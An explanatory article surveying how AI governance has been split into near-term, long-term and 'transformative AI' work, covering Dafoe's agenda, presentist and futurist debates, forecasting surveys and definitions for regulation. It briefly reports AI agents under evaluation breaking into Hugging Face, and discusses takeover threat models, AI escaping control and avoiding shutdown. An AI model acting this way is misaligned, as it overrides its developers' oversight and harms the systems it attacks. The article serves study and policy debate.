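# Near-term, long-term and "transformative AI governance": how the field of AI governance has been divided and named

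## Two meanings of "AI governance"

"AI governance" refers to the norms, laws, institutions and internal rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). The term also refers to the field that studies them.

The term "AI governance" covers very different kinds of work. A bank that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan may check whether the model rejects women more often than men with the same finances, and correct or withdraw the model if it does. Governments may negotiate limits on the most powerful AI systems because they fear that such systems will set off a war or escape human control. The bank's compliance officer and the diplomat both work in AI governance, but they may have read none of the same books and would describe a failure in their job quite differently.

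A compliance officer uses "AI governance" in its mainstream sense of managing the AI that organisations and governments have now. The other sense comes from researchers who wanted to prepare the world for far more powerful AI, many of them out of concern for the very long-term future. A diplomat might use the term in either sense.

### Governing the AI in use now

Inside a company, AI governance is close to what accountants call internal control. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022) borrows IBM's definition: the ability to "direct, manage and monitor" an organisation's AI activities. At a bank that uses AI models to assess loan applications, directing would mean deciding which loans a model may settle alone and who answers for the result. Managing would include keeping a list of the models in use and the data behind them. Monitoring would continue after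 launch, because applicants change and a model that was fair last year may not be fair now. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 also covers governance within an organisation, setting requirements for its "AI management system".

A definition like IBM's covers only what an organisation does with its own AI. It gives the bank no way to deal with an effect that arises only because every bank has bought a similar model, and it doesn't cover who makes the rules the bank has to follow. Both are matters of public policy, and people call that AI governance too.

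The paper by Zhang and colleagues shifts from one sense to the other. It quotes IBM on what an organisation does with its own AI, then models a contest between AI firms, which want the highest return from their technology, and regulators, which want to reduce its dangers without stifling innovation. The model is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first, knowing that a follower will then choose the best reply. When the regulator leads, it picks the rule that works best given how firms will respond. Zhang and colleagues also consider the game with the firm as leader, and match one version to civilian AI and the other to military and safety-critical AI. The bank's bias check would enter such a model only as part of a firm's reply to a rule.

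"AI governance" in the sense of public policy on AI is a very wide subject. When António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, he spoke of effects on economies, jobs, elections and the balance of security between states (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). The subject is also no longer confined to specialists. *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. This use of the term could include a treaty on superhuman machines, so the longtermist use can look like one part of it. The longtermist use differs because it includes a view about which part of the subject matters most.

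### Preparing for far more powerful AI

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority. The usual argument is that people who will live thousands of years from now count for as much as people alive today, that there may be enormously many of them, and that some of what the present generation does will make a lasting difference to how they live, or to whether they live at all. The last claim is the hardest to support, since the effects of most human actions seem to fade within decades or centuries, though the effects of extinction would not.

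This is why longtermists are interested in existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be an existential catastrophe if civilisation recovered. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might be one, even if it killed comparatively few people. People who are not longtermists can also want to prevent extinction, because it would kill everybody now alive.

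The best-known statement of AI governance in this tradition is Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. *AI Governance* defines the field as one that "studies how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI systems", with attention to politics, economics, military affairs and ethics. Dafoe separates this from AI safety, the technical study of how to build AI that does what people want. Governance deals with the institutions around AI development, and with whether the people building AI have the incentives, time and organisational support to do it well.

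Dafoe illustrates the problem with a scenario set one year in the future. A leading AI laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities within six to 24 months, in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion, strategy or AI research itself. Nobody can tell which ability will arrive first, how modest abilities might combine into a much larger one, or how hard it will be to build the system safely. The scenario raises the questions of what the laboratory should do and what governments should already have arranged by then. Dafoe calls preparing for this case, "along with all other high-stakes implications of advanced AI", the AI governance problem.

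The agenda names four sources of catastrophe. Surveillance, manipulation and autonomous weapons could make totalitarian rule very hard to end. AI could lead to a war between great powers, by giving an advantage to whoever strikes first or by speeding up a crisis beyond what humans can manage. Superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values could cause "human extinction or other permanent loss in value". Competition could erode everything people care about, as each actor gives up a little more of its values to keep up with its rivals. Dafoe treats all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, and expects them to affect other countries and future generations.

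In the preface, Dafoe explains the choice to focus on extreme risks. Dafoe chose risks over opportunities because risks are often more urgent to anticipate and markets are often less likely to deal with them. Dafoe chose extreme risks over moderate ones because the intended readers were scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who already put extreme stakes first. Many of them were in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Dafoe adds that the focus does not necessarily imply that extreme dangers are likely, or even that they are the most important ones.

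That disclaimer is somewhat at odds with the abstract, which describes consequences "of a magnitude and on a timescale to dwarf other global concerns". A reader who believed the abstract would not think the focus was chosen to suit a particular audience. The disclaimer still matters for understanding later disputes over the field, because it means that someone can work on Dafoe's questions without believing that a biased credit model is a lesser problem.

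The agenda's most clearly longtermist remark is that the world neglects advanced AI partly because of "massive global and intergenerational externalities". But Dafoe also cites a survey of AI experts in which the median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would surpass humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. Dafoe warns that these forecasts are not especially reliable, but anyone who took them even somewhat seriously would have reason enough to worry about people already alive.

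### What separates the two uses

The two meanings of "AI governance" are clearer when compared by the systems each covers, its users' motives, the harms they fear, and the people they expect to act. The split is often described as near-term versus long-term, but those terms mix several questions together.

The two meanings now overlap in the systems they cover. One can apply to a small, narrow credit model, while Dafoe is concerned with "advanced AI", which a footnote in the agenda explains as systems substantially more capable, and more dangerous, than those existing in 2018. By that measure, the leading models that companies sell in 2026 are advanced AI, and a bank may well be using one to answer its customers. Because the comparison is with 2018 and AI has since improved, work that once counted as preparation now concerns products on the market.

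A more lasting difference is whether people can learn from the harm. When a credit model is biased, the bank or its regulator can count the refusals, compare groups of applicants, compensate people and try again. Monitoring, in IBM's sense, assumes that an organisation will learn from its failures. Nobody could learn from human extinction, and a permanent dictatorship would resist review. Those who fear such outcomes therefore have to argue from scenarios, partial analogies and early warning signs, which are much weaker evidence than records of loan decisions. Sceptics of the longtermist use of the term fairly point out this weakness. But weak evidence does not show that the danger is small, and waiting for better evidence is risky if the harm cannot be undone.

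Whether a company or a state is acting is a poor test of which meaning of "AI governance" applies. Dafoe's scenario begins in a company, and much of it depends on what that company decides. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) takes its idea of AI governance from Dafoe's agenda, and it counts company decision-makers and standard-setting bodies as "policymakers" along with lawmakers and national security officials. The paper focuses on computing power because large collections of specialised chips are easier to detect and count than data or algorithms, and a few firms dominate key steps in making them. A government could therefore require cloud providers to report very large training runs, or join an international registry of chips.

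Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from these controls, partly to protect privacy. A typical credit model would use too little computing to be covered, so the bank's applicants would need some other protection.

The longtermist use is named for a motive, and motive is the hardest of the four to observe. One official may want a chip registry to lower the risk of extinction, another to keep a rival country from catching up, and a third because a few companies own too much of the hardware, but the registry would be the same. A label based on motive describes the people doing the work and can mislead anyone who applies it to the work itself.

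### A definition wide enough for both

Dafoe later offered a definition that covers both the bank and the treaty. *AI Governance*, Dafoe's opening chapter in the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, gives the term a descriptive and a normative sense. Descriptively, it means the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. The normative sense adds the hope that these will promote good decisions, which Dafoe describes as "effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate, adaptive".

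The descriptive half covers governance of any quality, so a bank with a careless approval process still has AI governance in this sense, even if it is bad. The normative half sets the standard, and its five adjectives can conflict. For example, two governments might secretly agree on strict limits for the most powerful systems. The deal could be safe and effective, but the excluded countries would not consider it inclusive and might not consider it legitimate.

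A definition that covers everything from a bank's internal rules to an arms treaty doesn't help in deciding what to work on. Dafoe widened the definition but kept his earlier focus on advanced AI. The chapter repeats the 2018 formula about the transition to advanced AI as "one formulation" of the field, and states an emphasis on significantly more advanced technology.

The 2018 agenda began its list of catastrophic risks with robust totalitarianism, whereas the Handbook chapter, drawing on a 2020 essay, begins with "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". It describes a path that starts with workers receiving a smaller share of economic output and AI-filtered communication leaving people more divided and easier to manipulate. These are ordinary subjects of public policy, but in the chapter they lead towards one of the extreme outcomes. A later part of the chapter groups bias, alignment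 (giving an AI system the goals its users intend) and control under a single heading, and so treats the problems of the credit model and the superhuman machine as related.

Dafoe therefore proposes "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later. An example might be an independent auditor with a legal right to inspect models, who could begin with lending and move on to more powerful systems as the auditor's skills and authority grew. Whether much present work scales in this way is an empirical question that the proposal does not settle. For example, a method for comparing loan refusals between men and women may be of little use for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers.

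### The UN call of November 2026

A recent case shows that the two uses work badly as separate categories. On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres called on UN member states to begin discussions on a multilateral "AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), which carries the UN News Service's report, lists the framework's proposed contents: shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and support to help every country implement them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) gives a timetable of one year.

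Much of this could have come from Dafoe's agenda. The Barbadian prime minister, Mia Mottley, told reporters that participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models, the most capable ones, under human control. EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Guterres also referred to AI developers' warnings of risks to humanity's existence.

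At the summit, Guterres also pressed for countries to test AI in their own languages. allAfrica reports from a brief by a UN-backed scientific panel that models perform far worse and can be less safe in many languages, from African ones to Caribbean creoles. As in the bank example, the system serves some groups worse than others, and the remedy is to measure the problem and correct it. Asked whether an AI laboratory should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in Barbados, Mottley said yes, and she also wanted a "kill switch" for her government. At the Security Council the next day, Guterres discussed both AI in nuclear command systems and the spread of falsehoods in a single speech, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

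Guterres's call belongs largely with the longtermist use of "AI governance" because of its provisions on advanced models, but its motives were closer to the mainstream use. He gave a diplomat's reasons: peace, accountability, fairness between rich and poor countries, and the movement of power from states to a few companies.

Shared vocabulary can hide the difference. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Guterres named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequality as "three existential threats". In the technical sense of "existential", inequality would qualify only if it led to extinction or to some other loss that humanity could never repair. Guterres was using the word as most people do, for a threat of the most serious kind, so a longtermist who agreed with him could have a different claim in mind.

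The framework has not been worked out yet. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, and the member states will decide whether most of the money and attention goes to independent oversight of frontier models or to help with local testing.

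## What "near-term" and "long-term" refer to

People who divide up AI governance usually sort its issues into "near-term" and "long-term". A near-term issue is, loosely, a problem that is already here or about to arrive, such as biased lending or loss of privacy. "Long-term" may mean that a problem would come from much more advanced AI, or that its effects would last a very long time. A problem can have one of these properties without the other.

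### Presentists and futurists

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes a split among AI experts between "presentists", who want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to the radically transformative AI that might come later. Baum admits that this is a generalisation, since some experts want both.

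The split is older than the present debate. Early AI researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When that didn't happen, most of the field turned to narrow systems for particular tasks, and many researchers came to see talk of human-level AI as bad for their reputation. In the 2010s, deep learning systems improved quickly, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the old predictions back into serious discussion. Presentists responded that this discussion distracted from the harm AI was already doing.

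Motives vary within both factions. Some of Baum's futurists want to build general intelligence, which they regard as the field's great ambition. Others are ethically concerned about future generations and take up AI only because it might affect those generations, as nuclear war or global warming might. Presentists mostly start from the kind of AI they can build and test today. Some go on to study its social effects, such as racial bias in criminal sentencing, while others think that work is someone else's responsibility.

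Baum therefore wanted to distinguish instead between "intellectualists", who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who develop it for the good of society. The critic of biased sentencing and the philosopher worried about extinction would both be societalists. They would still disagree about which effects matter most, but Baum regards that as ordinary politics, in which people look for common interests and compromise.

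### Why each side might need the other

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, applied the time labels to issues, whereas Baum had applied them to kinds of AI. Their short-term issues are immediate or imminent challenges, such as privacy and algorithmic bias, and their longer-term issues are less certain ones, such as the risk that AI develops broad superhuman capabilities. They think it is a mistake to see the two sets as disconnected, and they give researchers working on each set a reason to take work on the other seriously.

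Researchers with long-term concerns should look at the short term because research directions, policies and collaborations developed now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. Dafoe's proposal of "scalable governance", in which an auditor starts on lending models, relies on the same reasoning.

The argument assumes that early choices last. That is plausible for laws and agencies, which are hard to abolish, and less plausible for technical methods designed around one kind of model. It also assumes that people can tell now which choices will help. But parliament might, for example, decide that because such an auditor exists, far more capable systems need no other oversight.

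Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh also think that people working on short-term issues could benefit from long-termists' forecasting and contingency work. For example, an official writing rules for lending models would want to know whether banks will still use such models in five years or will have AI agents handle the whole conversation with the customer. This assumes the forecasts are good enough to act on. Contingency planning requires less accurate forecasts, because an official can prepare for several futures without knowing which will happen.

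A long-termist who accepts all this has reason to work on biased lending only to the extent that the work affects what happens later. Someone who thinks discrimination is wrong regardless of its consequences may find that support weak. The two could still back the same law, which would be enough for many purposes.

### Four dimensions behind two words

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, agree that researchers have different priorities but think "near-term" and "long-term" describe the differences badly. Even a single author may define the two terms by different standards. The paper cites a 2017 career guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today" and long-term issues as those that arise only, or to a much greater extent, once AI is much more advanced. The first definition is based on dates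 and the second on technology, so AI-written propaganda, which exists today and could become much worse as AI improves, fits both.

They separate four dimensions:

- Capabilities: whether to focus on current AI systems or on much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to focus on immediate effects on society or on possible effects much further into the future.
- Certainty: whether to focus on effects that are fairly certain and well understood or on more speculative ones.
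- Extremity: whether to focus on effects of every size or to give priority to those that may be particularly large.

Capabilities, impacts, certainty and extremity are all matters of degree. People who call an issue near or distant may be referring to its capabilities or its impacts. Certainty and extremity are closer to motives for working on an issue or setting it aside. The AI researcher Andrew Ng was objecting to a lack of certainty when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, since he thought nobody knew enough yet to do useful work. The Open Philanthropy Project, a funder, appealed to extremity when it gave priority to developments "that would affect more people and more deeply".

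Prunkl and Whittlestone then plot capabilities against impacts, with more advanced AI further to the right and more distant effects higher up. They put the AI Now Institute, then at New York University, in the bottom left corner because it studies the immediate effects of current systems. The Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, which published Dafoe's 2018 agenda, is mostly along the top because it studies the distant effects of AI ranging from fairly ordinary to advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone place their own research in the upper left, which covers the medium- to long-term effects of near- to medium-term AI, and say they chose this area because others had neglected it.

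The upper left of the plot best shows why the plot is useful. A researcher there might ask how AI that depends on personal data is changing what people expect to keep private, and how that will affect society over several decades. This work is near-term in its technology and long-term in its effects, so a field divided only into near-term and long-term work could easily overlook it. The positions of the organisations are subjective impressions, though, and are not based on counting or scoring publications.

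Another proposal is to add a medium-term category. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* recommends more work on the applications and effects of AI over the next five to 15 years. It argues that near-term work tends to react to scandals, such as racial bias in software for parole decisions, while worries about human-level AI are too abstract to guide decisions today. The essay describes this as a case of the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are clear. Effects five to 15 years away might be foreseeable while there is still time to change them. But people who focus on this period can still disagree completely about what AI will be able to do within it.

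### The argument over 25 years

Prunkl and Whittlestone use a 2016 dispute in MIT Technology Review to illustrate the harm the two labels can do. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, had arranged a survey of 193 fellows of the main American AI association. Its only question was when "we" would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows answered. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and concluded that the experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity.

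Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Russell had taken the survey and answered "more than 25 years", yet he was worried. The survey had not asked about threats. Bostrom had asked some of the most cited AI researchers about them, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. Bostrom's argument also didn't depend on an early date, since his book doesn't claim that a breakthrough is imminent. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

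Etzioni had collected opinions about capabilities and used them to dismiss an extreme impact. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and tractable it was to work on the problem in 2016. Etzioni could have argued directly that if a danger is several decades away, people who know much more about the technology by then may be better placed to deal with it, and early efforts may be wasted.

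The comparison with climate change does not fully answer this version of the argument. Greenhouse gases build up in the atmosphere, so waiting makes the problem worse every year. Whether waiting is similarly harmful with AI depends on how long the safety research takes and how hard today's choices will be to reverse. A survey about the date of superintelligence cannot settle either point. In a short response that MIT Technology Review printed below the letter, Etzioni insisted that scientists should judge statements about AI risk by data, but the data in question were about when superintelligence would arrive.

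### Three cases

The credit model from the previous section becomes harder to label as near-term or long-term if its effects last. Suppose many banks use similar models that wrongly refuse loans to one ethnic group. Families in that group buy fewer homes and leave less to their children, whom the next model then rates as worse risks.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

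The third case is an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world and humans cannot get it back. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of a takeover within three years.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
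| Biased lending that affects generations | Current | Begin now and last for decades | Bias is measurable, but effects on grandchildren are hard to trace | Large if many banks are involved, but not existential |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Current | Immediate | High, because it happened | Limited compared with a takeover |
| AI takeover | Probably more advanced than today's | Could begin within years and be permanent | Low, with no precedent | As extreme as any risk |

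These scores are judgments, and several are debatable. A longtermist might not count even three generations of unfair lending as long-term, because longtermists usually think about centuries or more. The break-in looks near-term in every column, although AI agents acting against their developers' wishes used to be a standard example of a long-term concern.

The four dimensions cannot place the takeover case clearly, because "impacts" covers both when an effect begins and how long it lasts. Prunkl and Whittlestone list these separately when they describe how people use "near-term" and "long-term", but combine them in the final four. A takeover in 2028 would begin very soon and never end, so it would need two positions on the impacts axis.

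How far away a takeover seems also depends on whom one asks. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave 2050 as the date when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and the median superforecaster (a person with an unusually good record of predictions) gave 2047. Both dates assume that this happens this century. They are not forecasts of a takeover, since AI might seize control before reaching that level, or surpass it and remain under human control. Still, someone who trusts the panel and thinks a takeover would require roughly this level of ability will see a problem for the 2040s, while Christiano sees one for the next three years. Even 2050 is only 24 years away, just inside the horizon that Etzioni used in 2016.

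What falls in the middle category can also depend on whose forecast is used. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same panel when AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Counting from 2026, the public's date falls inside the Cambridge essay's band of five to 15 years, and the other two come before it.

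### Are there two communities?

Baum described two factions, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh described two "seemingly separate" communities of researchers. Two later studies used large collections of papers to measure how far apart the AI ethics and AI safety communities are. AI ethics is known for work on fairness and accountability, and AI safety for work on alignment and catastrophic risk.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Papers that matched only safety keywords counted as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They labelled each author in the same way,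 based on all of that author's papers, and studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

Of the collaborations studied, 83.1% were between authors in the same community. The figure was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. However, 51% of these authors had a mixed record, and the overall figure seems not to count them as a separate group. For every 100 links between two safety authors, the safety rate implies about 36 links between safety and ethics authors, and the ethics rate then implies about 77 links between two ethics authors. That puts 177 of 213 links within a community, which gives 83.1% without any links to a mixed group. The calculation must have left the mixed authors out or assigned each of them to a side, and either choice makes the field look more divided than it is.

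Roytburg and Miller also measured how often one author could reach another through a chain of at most five co-authorships. A safety author and an ethics author were connected in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% if the labels were random, so the separation is real. But the rate was 23.6% for two safety authors and only 15.0% for two ethics authors, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to connect with one another than with safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship also misses people who read and use each other's work without writing together.

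*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examines the content of 3,555 papers, of which 1,775 are from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 are safety papers. The safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from one to four on two measures. "Engagement" measured how directly the paper addressed the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. "Integration" measured how far it brought the two fields' concerns together. Any score below three counted as low.

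Most papers (95.4%) scored low on both measures, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "disengagement". Another 72 papers combined the two fields' concerns without discussing the other field's positions (coexistence), 59 did both (bridging), and 32 discussed the other field mainly to reject its approach (confrontation). Confrontation was more common in ethics papers (1.48%) than in safety papers (0.34%).

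Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to deal with the dispute, but their scores cannot show whether a paper's silence is deliberate. A paper that proposes a better test for bias in lending and never mentions AI safety counts as disengaged, though its authors may have had nothing to say on the subject. Most papers in any technical field keep to their own problem. Judging whether 95.4% is unusually high would require the same figure for another pair of neighbouring fields, which the study does not provide.

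The scoring is also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers by hand, and their initial agreement with the model was modest, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then read the model's reasons for the scores they disagreed with, and changed their own scores where they found the reasons convincing. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not a fully independent check.

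The two studies are compatible, even though one found that half of the regular authors had a mixed record and the other found hardly any papers that engaged with the opposing side. A researcher can publish on fairness one year and on robustness the next without writing about the dispute between ethics and safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found both fields working on how to explain a model's behaviour, on flawed benchmarks and on weak governance.

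Neither study sorted papers by time horizon. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say that the divide between ethics and safety is "often a proxy" for the one between present harms and long-term risks, but they did not test how good a proxy it is. Roytburg and Miller's keywords are reasons to doubt it. Their safety list includes "jailbreaking", which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, and people do that to chatbots every day. "AI governance" is on their ethics list and "existential risk" is on their safety list, so a paper that used both terms would count as mixed, regardless of its time horizon.

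## What "transformative AI governance" covers

The term "transformative AI" classifies AI by how much it changes society, regardless of how the system works or when it arrives, whereas "near-term" and "long-term" classify AI issues by time. It suits people who worry about extreme outcomes but don't want to claim that machines will think like humans or that the danger is decades away. Its users disagree about how much change is needed for AI to count as transformative.

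### How large a change?

The best-known definition of transformative AI comes from the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition roughly as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Karnofsky wanted a wider term than "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which usually means AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. An AI that read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to qualify, even if it couldn't do most human jobs.

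Since this left a lot to judgment, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of its wages.
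- An AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself become the main driver of such a transition.

Only the test about jobs and wages can be applied without first deciding that a revolution has happened. In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more.

Many readers think "transformative AI" means a much smaller change than intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser partly blames talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually refers to something far more modest. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history. They changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

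*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a 2023 review by Matthijs Maas for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), includes another definition. It describes transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever that was profitable.

If the world economy grows by 3% a year, the growth test requires about 30%. That would shorten the economy's doubling time from about 23 years to 2.6 years. After 25 years, an economy growing at 30% would be about 700 times its original size, compared with about twice at 3%. Growth of 6% would be extraordinary for the world economy and would cut the doubling time to about 12 years, but it would fall far short of the test.

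Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, ask instead whether anyone could undo the change. They call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could reverse it, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. Electricity is an example, because hospitals and trade now depend on it and removing it would probably kill huge numbers of people. Irreversibility has to be combined with some measure of importance, because people are also more or less stuck with the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from 1878, and nobody would call that a transformation of society.

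Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone distinguish three grades of transformative AI. The narrowest covers irreversible change in one important area, as when nuclear weapons changed relations between great powers. AI is simply "transformative" if it could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, and "radically transformative" if the change could be on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky's "transformative" is roughly their "radically transformative", so people who expect the same future can disagree about whether AI will be transformative because they define the word differently.

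### The AI of late 2026

Whether the AI of late 2026 counts as transformative depends on the definition. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, far short of a new industrial revolution, but the agents in METR's investigation were able to break into Hugging Face. The loosest definition, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote from Michael Horowitz, requires only that AI go beyond a narrow task and fall short of superintelligence.

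| Definition | What it requires | AI of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz | Ability beyond a narrow task, short of superintelligence | Meets it |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, narrow grade | Potential for irreversible change in one important area | Probably meets it, in cybersecurity |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle grade | Potential for irreversible change across most of life | Arguably meets it |
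| Growth test | Growth of about 30% a year, if used wherever profitable | Probably fails |
| Karnofsky, jobs and wages | Ability to do most 2016 jobs, or the work behind half of wages, unaided and at similar cost | Fails on jobs, closer on wages |
| Karnofsky, rough definition | A transition like the industrial revolution | Too early to tell |

The middle grade is the hardest to judge. Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build agents that break into computers, and similar agents can do many other kinds of work. The definition requires only potential, so a supporter can point to what such agents might do in medicine, schools or courts. A sceptic could reply that nearly any flexible technology has potential in that sense.

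The growth test assumes that AI is in full use, which makes the 3% figure harder to interpret. Factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note that economists see a similar delay with AI. Slow growth in 2026 may therefore partly reflect slow adoption. Even so, AI would need a great deal of unused potential to raise growth from 3% to 30%.

Today's AI does not appear to meet Karnofsky's jobs test, because much of the world's workforce in 2016 was growing food, building, driving or serving people face to face, and AI cannot do most of that work unaided at a similar cost. Whether it meets the wage version is less clear, because office work accounts for a larger share of the world's wages than of its jobs.

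Karnofsky's rough definition may be impossible to apply while the change is under way. Someone who saw an early steam engine in the 1770s couldn't have known that economic growth would keep accelerating for generations.

### Terms that a law can use

The LawAI review of concepts covers 101 definitions of 69 terms for advanced AI. Maas sorts the terms into four families:

- Form: what the system is like. "AGI" and "superintelligence" belong here.
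- Pathway: how people might build it. Examples are "whole-brain emulation" and definitions of "frontier model" based on the amount of computing used in training.
- Societal impact: what it does to the world. "Transformative AI" is the main example.
- Critical capability: a particular dangerous or decisive thing that it can do, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

Maas does not look for a single correct term, because people need definitions for different purposes. Engineers need to know what they are trying to build, social scientists what they are studying, and regulators which systems a rule applies to.

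Impact-based terms suit social scientists best because they let researchers discuss AI's effects on society without first settling which technical approach will succeed or whether one system will ever match humans at everything. They also make it easier to compare AI with earlier technologies, which historians know a good deal about. Maas warns that these comparisons can mislead where AI differs from those technologies, and that few people outside academic debates know the terms.

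The main drawback of "transformative AI" as a regulatory term is that people may be able to tell that AI is transformative only after it has spread through the economy. A regulator who has to approve a model before release cannot wait for that. Courts in many countries also give legal terms their ordinary meaning. Consultants have written for years that AI is "transforming" finance, so a judge might apply a law on "transformative AI" to a bank's chatbot, even though the law's drafters meant something like a second industrial revolution.

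Laws therefore tend to use a proxy, something easier to identify that is supposed to track what lawmakers care about. Maas uses the term "governance misspecification" for cases where the proxy fails to track it, either because lawmakers misunderstood the technology or because the technology changed.

In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" to keep powerful machines from its adversaries. Officials defined these computers by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Maas recounts in *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'* that officials revised the threshold six times, from 195 in 1991 to 85,000 by 2001, which is equivalent to doubling it about every 14 months. Computers improved so quickly that each limit soon covered fairly ordinary machines. According to the LawAI review, the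 controls became less effective over time at denying adversaries computing power, and may have damaged national security by holding back American industry.

A proxy can also fail because of its wording. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without completing an orbit, and so without strictly breaking the rule.

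A limit on the computing power used to train AI could become outdated, as the export limit did, if developers found ways to get dangerous abilities from less computing. Maas thinks capability-based terms may be the most promising for regulation because they are closer to the danger. But regulators can't test for a dangerous ability that nobody has thought of. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, recommend definitions that regulators can update faster than a legislature can amend a statute. That may not be enough, since the export limit became outdated even though officials updated it six times.

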